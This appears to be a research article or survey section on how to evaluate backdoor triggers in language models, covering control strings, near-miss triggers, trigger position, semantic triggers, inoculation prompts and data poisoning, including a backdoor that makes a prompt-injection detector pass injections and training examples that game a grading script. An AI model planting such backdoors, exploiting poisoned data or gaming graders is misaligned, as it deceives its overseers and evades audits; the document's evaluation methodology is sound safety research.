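| Llama student | Random | 47.4 | 28.4 | 8.1 | 0.190 |
| Gemma teacher | Random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 0.858 |
| Gemma student | Random | 79.2 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 0.537 |

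Among the models with the trigger at the end, ASR ranges only from 95.0% to 100.0%, but selectivity ranges from 0.005 to 0.910. The Llama student had a slightly lower ASR than the Qwen teacher, but it refused on only 5.8% of inputs with a control string, so it had learned to recognise "tq". Its own teacher had learned this much less well, so an evaluator can't infer a student's selectivity from its teacher's.

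Instruction-tuned models refuse readily, and a strange ending might make any model refuse. Sumit and colleagues also trained student models on data without triggered prompts. These students refused fewer than 3% of inputs with control strings, so the strings alone do not cause the refusals.

Models trained with the same recipe differed widely, which the averages don't show. All three Llama teachers with the trigger at the end refused on 100.0% of triggered inputs, but on the control strings they refused 39%, 91% and 82% of the time. The training examples evidently did not settle which other strings would cause a refusal, so that depended on details such as the order of the examples. An evaluator who trained only one model could have concluded that this recipe produces either a moderately selective backdoor or an indiscriminate one.

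Sumit and colleagues doubled the number of triggered prompts in the Qwen students' data from 150 to 300. Refusals after "tq" rose from 95.0% to 97.9%, but refusals after the control strings stayed at about 44%, probably because the data still contained no decoys.

### Two reasons for a fall in selectivity

Selectivity can fall because the model responds less to the trigger or because it responds more to other strings. If Δ stands for the change from teacher to student and C̄ for the mean rate on the control strings, then

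ΔS = ΔA − ΔC̄

The Qwen students with randomly placed triggers lost 0.475 in selectivity. Their refusal rate fell by 80 percentage points after "tq" and by 33 after the control strings. They refused 16.1% of triggered inputs and 12.0% of inputs with nothing added, so they had hardly learned the backdoor.

The corresponding Gemma students lost 0.321, but their refusals after the control strings rose from 14.1% to 25.5%. Sumit and colleagues describe this as a backdoor that transferred and became broader. That is correct, but the broadening accounts for only 11 of the 32 points lost. The other 21 come from a weaker response to the trigger itself. In the experiment with a phrase as the trigger, broadening accounts for about three-quarters of the loss.

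The Gemma students still had a working backdoor and were more likely than their teachers to refuse after a harmless string, but an evaluator who saw only the two changes in selectivity might think the Qwen students posed the greater problem. A selectivity near zero can mean that a model refuses after nearly every string, as the Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end did, or after few, as the Qwen students with the random trigger did. Evaluators therefore need to report the underlying refusal rates alongside selectivity.

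### Near misses around one symbol

Two of the six control strings contain a "q", but Sumit and colleagues did not test closer matches to the trigger, such as "TQ" or "tq.". Such tests matter because a model can ignore unrelated strings and still respond to ones that resemble the trigger.

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses near misses to evaluate 18 backdoored versions of three small language models. The models classify reviews as positive or negative, and each prompt ends with the cue "Sentiment:". The trigger is a single § after this cue, and it should make the model call positive reviews negative. Every review appears in six versions, including five controls that can each reveal whether the model learned a simpler rule than the intended one.

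| Version | Simpler rule it can expose |
|---|---|
| No § | Answer "negative" more often in general |
| § inside the review | Respond to § anywhere in the prompt |
| §. after the cue | Respond whenever § directly follows the cue |
| § § after the cue | Respond whenever the prompt ends in § |
| §§ after the cue | Respond to any run of § symbols after the cue |
| § after the cue | None, because this is the trigger |

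The version with two separated symbols is a particularly good test because it ends in the same token as the trigger (tokens are the units of text a language model processes). A model that relied only on the last token could not distinguish the two. On average, the backdoored models classified 98.4% of positive reviews as negative after the exact trigger and at most 9.4% in any control version.

Liu and colleagues count errors separately for positive and negative reviews. For version c and reviews whose true label is y, they compute

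Δe(c, y) = error rate of the backdoored model − error rate of the original model

The separation is necessary because a leaking backdoor pushes all answers in the same direction. If "§ §" makes a model answer "negative" more often, it will get more positive reviews wrong and more negative reviews right. With equal numbers of both, the change in accuracy is

ΔAccuracy = −( Δe(c, positive) + Δe(c, negative) ) / 2

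and the two errors can cancel out. One Llama model became 5.35 percentage points *more* accurate on business reviews followed by "§ §", even though its errors on positive reviews had risen by 7.48 points. According to the formula, its errors on negative reviews must have fallen by about 18 points. Judged by accuracy alone, the near miss would have appeared to do no harm.

Liu and colleagues built half of the backdoors with IMDb film reviews and half with Yelp business reviews, then tested all of them on both. They report the largest rise in errors across the four near misses and both kinds of review, instead of the mean, so that three good controls can't hide a bad one. Each figure below is an average over nine models.

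| Built with | Tested on | ASR (%) | Worst rise in control errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | IMDb | 98.6 | 3.7 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 98.1 | 3.1 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 99.8 | 3.6 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 97.0 | 9.9 |

The Yelp backdoors worked nearly as well on film reviews as on business reviews, but their control errors almost tripled. The errors rose in all nine models, by as much as 17 points in one. Liu and colleagues suggest that film reviews leave more room for mistakes because they are longer (197 words on average against 118) and more varied. Two datasets are too few to confirm this, but they show that a trigger can seem precise on the text an evaluator uses and be much less precise elsewhere, with almost no change in the attack success rate.

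Each model had to pass a preliminary test with the same five controls before it entered the final evaluation, so the low control errors only show how well the backdoors avoid these particular near misses. They may do worse on others, such as "§!" or a different rare symbol.

### Moving the trigger

A model may respond to the trigger only when it is in a particular position. Raghuram and colleagues tested this by varying the trigger's position independently in training and testing. These are the ASRs on film reviews, in percent, with "tell me seriously" as the trigger. The fixed position is just after the tenth word.

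| Position in training | Tested at end | At start | At random position | At fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2 | 67.9 | 35.2 | 42.1 |
| Start | 91.6 | 93.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Random | 69.9 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Fixed | 96.6 | 95.7 | 83.0 | 84.9 |

An auditor who knew the phrase but put it at random positions would have measured a 35.2% success rate for a backdoor that works 99.2% of the time. The position used in training is also not always the best one to test, since the model trained with the phrase after the tenth word responded more often when the phrase came at the end. Raghuram and colleagues think this is because a phrase in the middle of a sentence clashes with the surrounding words.

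Sumit and colleagues moved the control strings as well as the trigger, so the effect of the string can be separated from the effect of its position. These are refusal rates in percent for two groups of models trained with "tq" only at the end. The rates for the control strings are calculated as the rate for "tq" minus the published selectivity.

| Model | "tq" at end | Control at end | "tq" inside | Control inside |
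|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | 97.4 | 91.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama student | 86.6 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 0.9 |

The Qwen teachers' responses depended almost entirely on the string's position. Most strings triggered the backdoor at the end and few did inside the instruction, so the teachers' selectivity is close to zero in both positions. The Llama students needed both the right string and the right position.

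The rates at the end are lower than in the main experiment, where the Llama students refused on 96.9% of triggered inputs. For this test, Sumit and colleagues used the same format for the added strings at both positions, and it differed slightly from the training format. This difference probably explains the drop of about ten points. If so, punctuation and spacing can be part of what a model has learned.

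Unlike the Qwen and Llama teachers, the three Gemma teachers generalised to other trigger positions. They had seen "tq" only at the end, but they refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of inputs with "tq" inside the instruction. Their students refused on only 10% to 14% of these inputs, but on 85% to 88% when "tq" came at the end. Reference students that had no teacher also responded mainly to "tq" at the end. Sumit and colleagues conclude that the position of the trigger in a student's own training data determines where the backdoor works. They have no explanation for why only the Gemma teachers generalised.

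The Gemma results would mislead an evaluator who tested only one position. With strings inside the instruction, the students were 0.35 to 0.77 less selective than their teachers, which would suggest that distillation had removed most of the backdoor. With strings at the end, they were only 0.03 to 0.21 less selective.

### Did the trigger reach the model?

All these tests assume that the model receives the string the evaluator typed. In a deployed system, other software usually processes the prompt first. It adds markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and it may drop old messages, replace them with a summary or cut the text to a maximum length. If this processing removes the trigger, the model will behave normally, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it has no backdoor.

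A simulation with about 458,000 triggered prompts checked whether a planted string was still present in the final sequence of tokens, without running any language models. When the software kept only the last part of an overlong text, 79% of the strings at the start of the prompt disappeared, compared with 6% of those at the end. When it kept only recent messages, 67% of the strings at the start disappeared. The simulation limited prompts to between 512 and 2,048 tokens, much less than current models accept, so these losses would be smaller in many real systems, although an agent that reads long documents or runs for days can exceed those higher limits too.

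If d is the share of triggers that reach the model, A is the true rate of the behaviour with the trigger and B is the rate without it, then the evaluator will measure

A_measured = d·A + (1 − d)·B

Suppose a model refuses 99.5% of triggered inputs and 0.3% of others. If only 21% of the triggers reach it, the measured attack success rate (ASR) will be 0.21 × 99.5% + 0.79 × 0.3% ≈ 21%, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a weak backdoor.

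Control strings do not correct the error. If the software deletes them as often as it deletes the trigger, their measured rates move towards B in the same way, and

S_measured = d·A + (1 − d)·B − ( d·C̄ + (1 − d)·B ) = d·(A − C̄)

Measured selectivity shrinks by the same factor as the share of prompts in which the trigger reaches the model intact. If the software deletes the control strings less often than the trigger, the comparison is also unfair. Evaluators can avoid the problem by recording the tokens the model receives for every prompt and excluding prompts in which the string is missing or incomplete, since a fragment of a trigger may or may not set off the backdoor. They should also check that the trigger does not occur by chance in the prompts that are supposed to lack it, although it never did in the simulation.

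The model can also be faulty. Sumit and colleagues had to discard an early run with Gemma because their software failed to recognise the names of some saved weights and silently replaced them with random numbers. In the new run, they used a Gemma teacher only if it refused on at least 80% of triggered inputs and at most 20% of clean ones. Checking the model on inputs where the backdoor should certainly work makes it safer to interpret a low rate on other inputs.

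### Choosing the controls

A control string should resemble the trigger in everything except its identity. Strings with the same number of letters can still differ in token count. For Qwen and Llama, "tq", "zx", "vk" and "wz" are one token each, while "qv", "jx" and "zq" are two. For Gemma, "tq" is two tokens. The Llama teachers with the trigger at the end refused on 79.4% of inputs with one-token controls and 61.8% with two-token controls, which gives a selectivity of 0.21 or 0.38 depending on the controls used. For the Qwen teachers with the random trigger, the two-token controls had the stronger effect. Because the direction of the difference varies, an evaluator can't correct for token count afterwards and should include controls with the same token count as the trigger.

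The controls also need the same position, spacing and punctuation as the trigger. Running them on a clean model helps identify any that produce the target behaviour without a backdoor, which would make the trigger look less selective than it is.

Results for unrelated strings and near misses should not be averaged together, because they measure different things. Suppose a model responds to the trigger 100% of the time, to each of three near misses 90% of the time, and to nine unrelated strings never. The mean over all twelve controls is 22.5%, which gives a selectivity of 0.775. This fairly high score hides the fact that the model barely distinguishes the trigger from its near misses. Whether a response to a near miss counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. Someone filtering a dangerous trigger out of prompts needs to know every variant that works, while someone studying what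 the model learned needs to know where the variants stop working.

Six strings are also a small sample of those that could replace the trigger. The confidence intervals that Sumit and colleagues report account for the choice of instructions but treat the six strings as fixed. If the rates for individual strings varied with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an invented figure), the mean over six randomly chosen strings would have a standard error of 30/√6 ≈ 12 points. Testing more strings would reduce this part of the error, but testing more instructions would not.

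Gardner and colleagues recommend writing contrast sets before testing any model, and without looking at a model's answers while writing, because the examples otherwise come to reflect that model's quirks. They do allow a brief trial on a handful of examples to find out which kinds of change are worth the effort. In backdoor evaluations, an evaluator who has seen the results may be tempted to keep only the controls that make the model look selective for the trigger. For example, one of the Llama teachers with the trigger at the end refused on only 4% of inputs with "qv". An evaluator who chose "qv" as the only control after seeing the results would have reported a selectivity of about 0.96 for this teacher, although no Llama teacher of this kind scored above 0.61 across all six strings. Sumit and colleagues fixed their six strings before they saw any results.

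## How can a trigger that is a meaning rather than a string be tested?

The controls for "tq" were easy to choose because another pair of letters differs from it in little except which letters it contains. In a further experiment, Sumit and colleagues used the sentence "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." as the trigger. Another sentence can match it in wording, grammatical form, topic or meaning without matching it in all four. A model that refuses after this sentence may have learned to refuse after the word "climate", any polite reminder, anything about regulation, or only a reminder to take regulation into account.

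An evaluator can tell these rules apart by adding sentences for which the rules give different results. In the table below, "yes" means a model following the rule would refuse. The sentence about meeting rooms is one of the controls that Sumit and colleagues used, and the other sentences are invented.

| Added sentence | Relation to the trigger | Word rule | Form rule | Topic rule | Meaning rule |
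|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember how strictly officials enforce the rules now. | Paraphrase | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Please disregard the current regulatory climate. | Negation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officials publish new rules every spring. | Same topic | No | No | Yes | No |
| Please keep in mind the available meeting rooms. | Same form | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tomatoes need a warm climate. | Shared word | Yes | No | No | No |
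| The train leaves at noon. | Unrelated | No | No | No | No |

Each rule gives a different column, so the pattern of refusals can point to one rule, which a single control sentence can't do.

### Building a semantic contrast set

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses similar categories to look for accidental triggers after training with inoculation prompts. These prompts request the unwanted behaviour during training to make the model less likely to adopt it in general. The test prompts include rephrasings of the request, prompts with the same structure but unrelated content, harmless prompts that share the request's keywords, and irrelevant prompts.

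Rephrasings of the trigger are weak evidence here because they contain a request for the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* found that such requests could elicit the behaviour even after fine-tuning on safe examples, though less strongly. If a harmless sentence about the concepts of good and evil elicits it, the training is a much more likely cause.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds two kinds of negation to clean training examples to narrow a trigger. A direct negation denies the original prompt ("You are not a malicious assistant"), while a semantic negation asks for the opposite in positive words ("You are a kind assistant"). Both are also useful as test prompts, because a model that responds to the direct negation but not to the semantic one is probably reacting to the wording rather than the meaning.

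If a trigger has several parts, an evaluator can leave out one part at a time. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for an image generator whose trigger is a description of a scene with a cat and a butterfly in a yard. Some controls omit the cat, the butterfly or the action, and others describe a similar scene, such as a dog chasing a butterfly.

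Triggers that are situations need the same treatment. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models that had learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. The models answered ordinary questions normally, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was in a classroom-style wrapper. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone does not cause the behaviour. But the wrapper combined a mention of a class, a line to fill in, a remark about errors and an assurance of legitimate purposes. Removing these one at a time would show whether the models respond to the teaching situation or only to one of the phrases.

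Paraphrases also need checking, since a small change in meaning can change the right answer to the prompt. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) uses Opus 4.6 to propose 8 to 15 synonyms for a trigger word, then uses a language model to judge whether each new prompt keeps the original's meaning, answer and fluency. The trigger in that experiment is the word itself, and the prompt with the synonym is the clean prompt, so backdoor behavior on that prompt counts as leakage. It would count as a success if the trigger were defined by its meaning.

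### Control sentences that give opposite verdicts

Sumit and colleagues compared their phrase with six control sentences, each eight words long and beginning with "Please". Three mention outside circumstances: the available meeting rooms, the timing of a meeting and the weather on a trip. The other three ask for a particular kind of reply: a clear explanation, a concise answer or numbered steps.

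The Qwen teachers refused 99.8% of prompts with the trigger, 44.9% with a control sentence and 0.2% with nothing added. The two kinds of control gave very different results, although the teachers' selectivity of 0.549 suggests a moderately precise trigger. The control rates below, in percent, are calculated from the published selectivities.

| Model | Trigger | Circumstance sentences | Reply sentences | Selectivity against circumstances | Selectivity against reply |
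|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99.8 | 82.7 | 7.1 | 0.171 | 0.927 |
| Student | 96.0 | 85.3 | 26.8 | 0.107 | 0.692 |

An evaluator who happened to write only reply sentences would have reported that the model had learned the trigger almost perfectly, while one who wrote only circumstance sentences would have reported that the model barely recognised it.

Shared wording can't explain most of the high refusal rate for circumstances. The meeting-rooms sentence repeats five of the trigger's eight words, but the other two sentences share only "Please" and "the" with it. Even if the teachers refused every time after the meeting-rooms sentence, those two would need to average about 74% to give a mean of 82.7%. The teachers seem to have learned something like "refuse when the prompt ends with a remark about outside circumstances".

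The low rate on reply sentences could also be a result of the clean training examples. Requests for a clear or concise answer are common in ordinary instructions, so those examples may already have taught the teachers to comply with such requests. If so, these sentences were easy controls, and 0.927 is weak evidence of how precisely the teachers had learned the phrase.

Distillation extended the refusals to reply sentences, where the rate rose from 7.1% to 26.8%. Doubling the number of triggered prompts in the students' data from 150 to 300 did not reduce refusals after the control sentences, which rose slightly from 56.1% to 60.8%. Students whose data contained no triggered prompts refused after only 0.3% of the control sentences, so the sentences do not cause refusals without the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues tested the phrase only in Qwen models. It also differs from "tq" in length and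 tokens as well as in having a meaning, so the experiment can't show that meaning caused the difference between the two triggers.

### One citation or every citation?

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) used a wider set of controls. Lelle trained adapters (small files of added weights) that make a Qwen model detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a language model's instructions. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made the detector label an injection as benign. RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.

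Lelle expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. He tested 42 prefixes in ten categories. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for two adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples.

| Prefix | 20 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53 | 100 |
| Other RFCs with a section number | 26 | 96 |
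| RFCs without a section number | 20 | 90 |
| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST with a section number | 4 | 17 |
| The same authorities without a section number | 3 | 18 |
| A section number alone | 0 | 5 |
| Random rare phrases | 1 | 3 |

An adapter trained without poison scored zero in every category. With 50 poisoned examples, the model responded to almost any RFC citation but rarely to other technical references, even those with the same form. Selectivity would be 0.04 measured against other RFCs and 0.83 measured against the other technical references, and both figures correctly describe the same model.

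The adapter with 20 poisoned examples responded to the exact trigger twice as often as to other RFCs. Lelle suggests that the model nearly memorises the phrase at first, then moves to the simpler rule as it sees more examples. This is plausible, but the table has only one adapter for each number of examples.

Lelle calls the rule "token-level", meaning the model responds to "RFC" and not to technical citations in general. The trigger also worked every time in lower case or without the space before the number, so the rule is not tied to one exact spelling. A useful further probe would be "per Request for Comments 8472", which keeps the meaning but removes the abbreviation.

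Llama 3.2 1B learned a different rule from the same trigger. It responded to prefixes beginning with a lower-case "per" about 90% of the time and to others about 5% of the time. One of the "random" control phrases began with "per", and it worked too. Averages over categories can hide a rule like this. Of the four citations with section numbers from other authorities, two begin with "per". If those two worked 90% of the time and the other two 5%, the category would average about 48%, and an evaluator might conclude that the model had partly learned the idea of a technical citation.

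Such overlaps also make it hard to show that a model has learned a meaning. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a Qwen model that gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time after its duck-related trigger phrase, 23.8% after the new phrase "it quacks like a duck", and near 0% without a trigger. The paper concludes that the model learned the concept of ducks, but the new phrase contains the word "duck", so a rule about that word explains its effect equally well. Testing the model on "mallard", which names a duck without using the word, and on "duck under the beam", which uses the word in another sense, would help separate the two explanations.

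### Inoculation prompts that become triggers

Dubiński and colleagues found that models responded to prompts with similar, opposite and apparently unrelated meanings. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, plus about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Models trained this way can adopt the Hitler persona when that instruction is present and behave normally without it.

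The researchers then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts). They asked the models for their name 1,000 times under each test prompt, always with the formatting instruction. The table shows how often the reply contained "Hitler".

| System prompt in the test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
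|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The exact inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

Substantial rates also appeared with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, and with prompts that shared only a few words with the original. (Inoculation failed in one of the ten models, and Dubiński and colleagues left it out of these comparisons.)

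The middle column affects how strong each result is as evidence. The exact prompt suppressed the persona in models trained without inoculation, so its effect in the inoculated models must come from the inoculated training. "Be funny" is weaker evidence because it raised the rate by 38 points even in models trained without inoculation, so some of its effect in the inoculated models may be unrelated to its resemblance to the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that some test prompts raised the rate in models without inoculation and others lowered it, with no consistent pattern.

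Another inoculation prompt, an instruction to answer personal questions with "a response that a well-known 20th-century person might have given", produced a much narrower trigger. The persona appeared in about 90% of replies with this prompt and never without a system prompt. It never appeared when the researchers deleted just "well-known" or just "20th-century". But it appeared at substantial rates with some paraphrases, including an instruction to answer "in the manner of a notable figure from the 20th century".

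This is better evidence of a learned meaning than the duck phrase, because a small change in wording stopped the behaviour while a large one that kept the meaning did not. However, the prompt is a fair description of Hitler, so it might also bring out the persona in a model trained without inoculation. This prompt would therefore also need the comparison in the table above.

It is too early to say whether meaningful prompts make narrower triggers than meaningless ones. A LessWrong post, *inoculation prompting hides misalignment*, reports that pattern. After training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", only similarly evil sentences brought out the misalignment, and that sentence already made an untrained model misbehave 39.7% of the time. After training with "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all.", four unseen sentences also worked. But Dubiński and colleagues used the same "malicious,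 evil" prompt with GPT-4.1 and insecure code, and their models also gave misaligned answers after "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor models trained on secure code did so. The two results may differ because of the models or the choice of test sentences.

### A token with a taught meaning

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental matches by using a word the model had never seen. They added a new "quarantine token" to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, and trained the model on documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in the mode named by this token and safely elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice while the token was in the system prompt.

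They tested the model without the token, using "You are an AI assistant" with or without the name of a mode. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Mode in the system prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17 |
| Quarantine | 51 | 37 |
| Simulation | 43 | 33 |
| Sandbox | 38 | 27 |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rates were 0% and 2% for all four prompts, so the words alone do not cause the behaviour. "Quarantine" raised the rates to roughly those of a comparison model that had the same fine-tuning but had never been given the documents. That model's rates were 49% and 41% without any cue.

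All three modes are related in meaning to the token, but all three prompts also have the form "in ... mode", which resembles some of the training prompts. A prompt with "holiday mode" or "standard mode" would show how much of the rise comes from the form. Without such a control, the results show that the trigger leaks to other prompts, but not whether it does so because they are similar in meaning.

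O'Brien and colleagues also tested models they had trained by rewarding dangerous advice. They put "not" before the token's mode in the system prompt, and they tried replacing the token with three English words, chosen by asking the models for synonyms. Only "quarantine" worked about as well as the token, and the effect varied between training runs.

The negation gave three different results in three runs. One model was misaligned both on requests for advice and on unrelated questions. Another kept giving risky advice but was less misaligned on the unrelated questions. The third was less misaligned on both, but none of the three behaved well throughout. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the trigger depends more on the token's presence than on its meaning in context. The effect of "quarantine" complicates this conclusion, because that word is not the token. Both results fit a model that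 responds to any mention of the concept, whether or not the sentence says the concept applies.

### Failed trigger or broader trigger?

A model that responds to sentences its designer didn't intend as triggers may have learned a broader trigger perfectly well, even if the designer calls the trigger a failure. The training data may not have contradicted the broader trigger, as with the Qwen teachers that refused after almost any two letters. A claim about a broader trigger still has to rule out some results. For example, "the model responds to RFC citations" could have been false, whereas "the model responds to related prompts" fits almost any result.

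One way to measure this is to leave out the exact trigger and compare other members of the proposed category with inputs outside it:

category selectivity = mean rate on other members − mean rate on non-members

For Lelle's adapter with 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations average 93% and citations of other authorities with section numbers average 17%, a difference of 0.76. The phrase-trained Qwen teachers also score 0.76 if the category is "sentences about outside circumstances" (82.7% against 7.1%), although their ordinary selectivity was only 0.549. Their students score 0.59, so the students had a vaguer category than the teachers as well as a broader response.

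These figures are generous because the categories fit results already known. A fair test would state the rule first and then try it on new sentences. For the Qwen teachers, these could include remarks about circumstances without "Please", and polite requests that concern neither circumstances nor the reply. High rates on the remarks and low rates on the requests would support the broader trigger. A gradual decline in rates, with no clear boundary, would suggest the model had learned only a loose resemblance.

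Repeated training runs also help, because models trained on the same data should mostly agree about new prompts if the data determine a broader rule. The rates for "be funny" ranged from 0% to 90%, which is hard to reconcile with one shared rule. Agreement within one model family may not hold in another, as the Qwen and Llama adapters show.

Another test measures a harmless behaviour that the model learns alongside the unwanted one. In *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) point out that any fixed pattern in the training data can become a condition for everything the model learns there. A prompt that works through its meaning should instead restrict mainly the behaviour it describes. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, some of the risky advice was in German or in Shakespearean English. Without the token, the models kept using these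 styles while giving less risky advice, which suggests that the token's taught meaning mattered. But that meaning was not the whole explanation, because teaching the model that the token stood for harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking, also reduced misalignment outside the token's mode. The average reduction was 9 points for risky advice and 13 points on the other tests.

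## Which part of the training data taught the model the behaviour?

Control strings and paraphrases can show that a model responds to a particular trigger, but not which training examples taught it to do so. The model learns from all of its training data together, and the poisoned examples, though the obvious candidates, often don't determine on their own which of their features it associates with the behaviour.

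Suppose that in every example with the target behaviour, the user asks for a list of numbers and is called Michael. Let b_task be the part of the behaviour that the model ties to the request, and b_trigger the part it ties to the name. These examples require only that

b_task + b_trigger = 1

If every training example with the behaviour has both the name and a request for numbers, the examples show only that b_trigger + b_task = 1, where the two terms are the effects of the name and the request. A model whose behaviour depends only on the request fits these examples perfectly. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because data in which two features always occur together can't identify their separate effects. Adding requests for numbers from other users, with normal answers, gives a second equation, b_task = 0, so b_trigger must be 1.

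### Clean data that creates a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, the researchers told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for users called Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so none of the 5,000 poisoned examples contains a German word. For the clean examples, the same model wrote lists without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on these lists. A student can pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated outputs if both start from the same model, an effect called subliminal learning.

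The researchers asked each student ten conversational questions, five times each, and a language classifier identified the German replies. These are the results when the user was called Michael.

| Training data | Training steps | German replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 400 | 0% |
| The same lists, trained for longer | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | 7,820 | At most 4.0% |
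| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 8,210 | 72.0% |

The student trained on the mixture never answered in German when the user had another name or none. Adding clean data also lengthens training, but the second row rules out the extra steps as the explanation. The researchers ran this control only for the largest mixture. The few German replies in the third row were about as common with names the student had never seen as with Michael, so they don't indicate a learned trigger either.

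The backdoor comes from the contrast between the clean and poisoned lists, so it makes no sense to attribute a share of it to each. Removing the clean lists and retraining lowers the rate by 72 points. Removing the poisoned lists also lowers it by 72 points, because students trained only on clean lists never answer in German. Adding the two contributions would give 144 points for a 72-point effect.

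With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% both when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned. It peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second, independent set of runs gave 36.7% with 30% poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

The name is necessary. When the researchers deleted the names from every example, poisoned and clean, the German rate was 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90% with the names. They also trained student models to prefer owls using number lists. Unpoisoned models already name the owl as their favourite animal more often for some user names than for others, so the researchers subtracted the rise in owl answers for control names from the rise for Michael. The difference was 0.4 points without clean data and 49.8 points with 100,000 clean lists.

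These experiments provide less evidence about how precise the trigger is. The control prompts used James, Alice, Charlie, Diana or no name, and none used a name as close to the trigger as "Mike" or "Michaela".

### Birds, reward hacking and digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual way to acquire a behaviour, and homeopathic learning might have been specific to it, so the researchers repeated the test without a teacher model. They fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Such training can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. With these poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it did this in at most 10.0% of replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which James or Alice got bird names still in use, raised the rates to 71.9% and 77.3%. The rates for the control names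 stayed at or below 6.1%.

The language model that judged these replies was lenient. A human rater checked 220 replies it had scored as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. If that share applied to the 77.3%, the true rate would be about 43%. But the leniency can't explain the contrast with other names, because the doubtful replies also appeared only for Michael.

The control for training steps is weaker here than in the German experiment. The researchers trained Gemma for the same number of steps on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples, and the rate was 7.7%. This shows that extra steps and clean data are not enough without sufficient poison, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model trained for as long on 600 poisoned examples alone. A comparison at a fixed size of 5,000 examples fills most of this gap. The rate was at most 4.9% when all the examples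 were poisoned, but 39.4% to 61.2% for Qwen when 2% to 15% of them were poisoned.

The effect was smaller with inoculation prompts, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced. The poisoned examples were replies that game a stated criterion, such as a definition stuffed with keywords when the user rewards keywords. Each came with a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Every training set had 970 examples, so all students trained for the same number of steps.

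A student trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Part of that small gap may come from reporting each student at the worst of its five epochs (passes through the data), since students trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same measure. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary one. Vetting the poisoned examples by training a model on them alone would therefore have revealed almost none of this misalignment.

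An experiment with an image classifier shows most clearly which inputs the behaviour spreads to when clean data is missing. Researchers put a small white square in the bottom right corner of 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. Half of the unpoisoned digits had a square in the bottom left corner, so "any square means 7" would not fit the data. The researchers tested whether a square in the bottom right corner also made the model label the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although these were never poisoned.

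| Added to the poisoned set | 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the square, classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| 9,000 correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 without the trigger | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more correctly labelled digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Without the added clean digits, the network learned to answer 7 but tied that answer to the wrong feature. It classified 83.5% of digits 0 to 4 as 7 even when they had no trigger. Adding clean digits broke that link and left the trigger square as the only feature that could explain the label. In the German experiment, a similar link between the behaviour and the task would not be visible, because a list of integers looks the same in both languages.

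Some poisoned data teaches the behaviour on its own. Training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned on 19% to 25% of questions with no trigger. When those examples carried an inoculation prompt and 30,000 ordinary instructions were added, the rate was 49% to 54% on questions with the prompt and 3% to 5% on questions without it. Here the ordinary instructions confined an existing behaviour to a trigger. An evaluator who tested only ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that adding those instructions had fixed the misalignment.

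### Which clean data has this effect?

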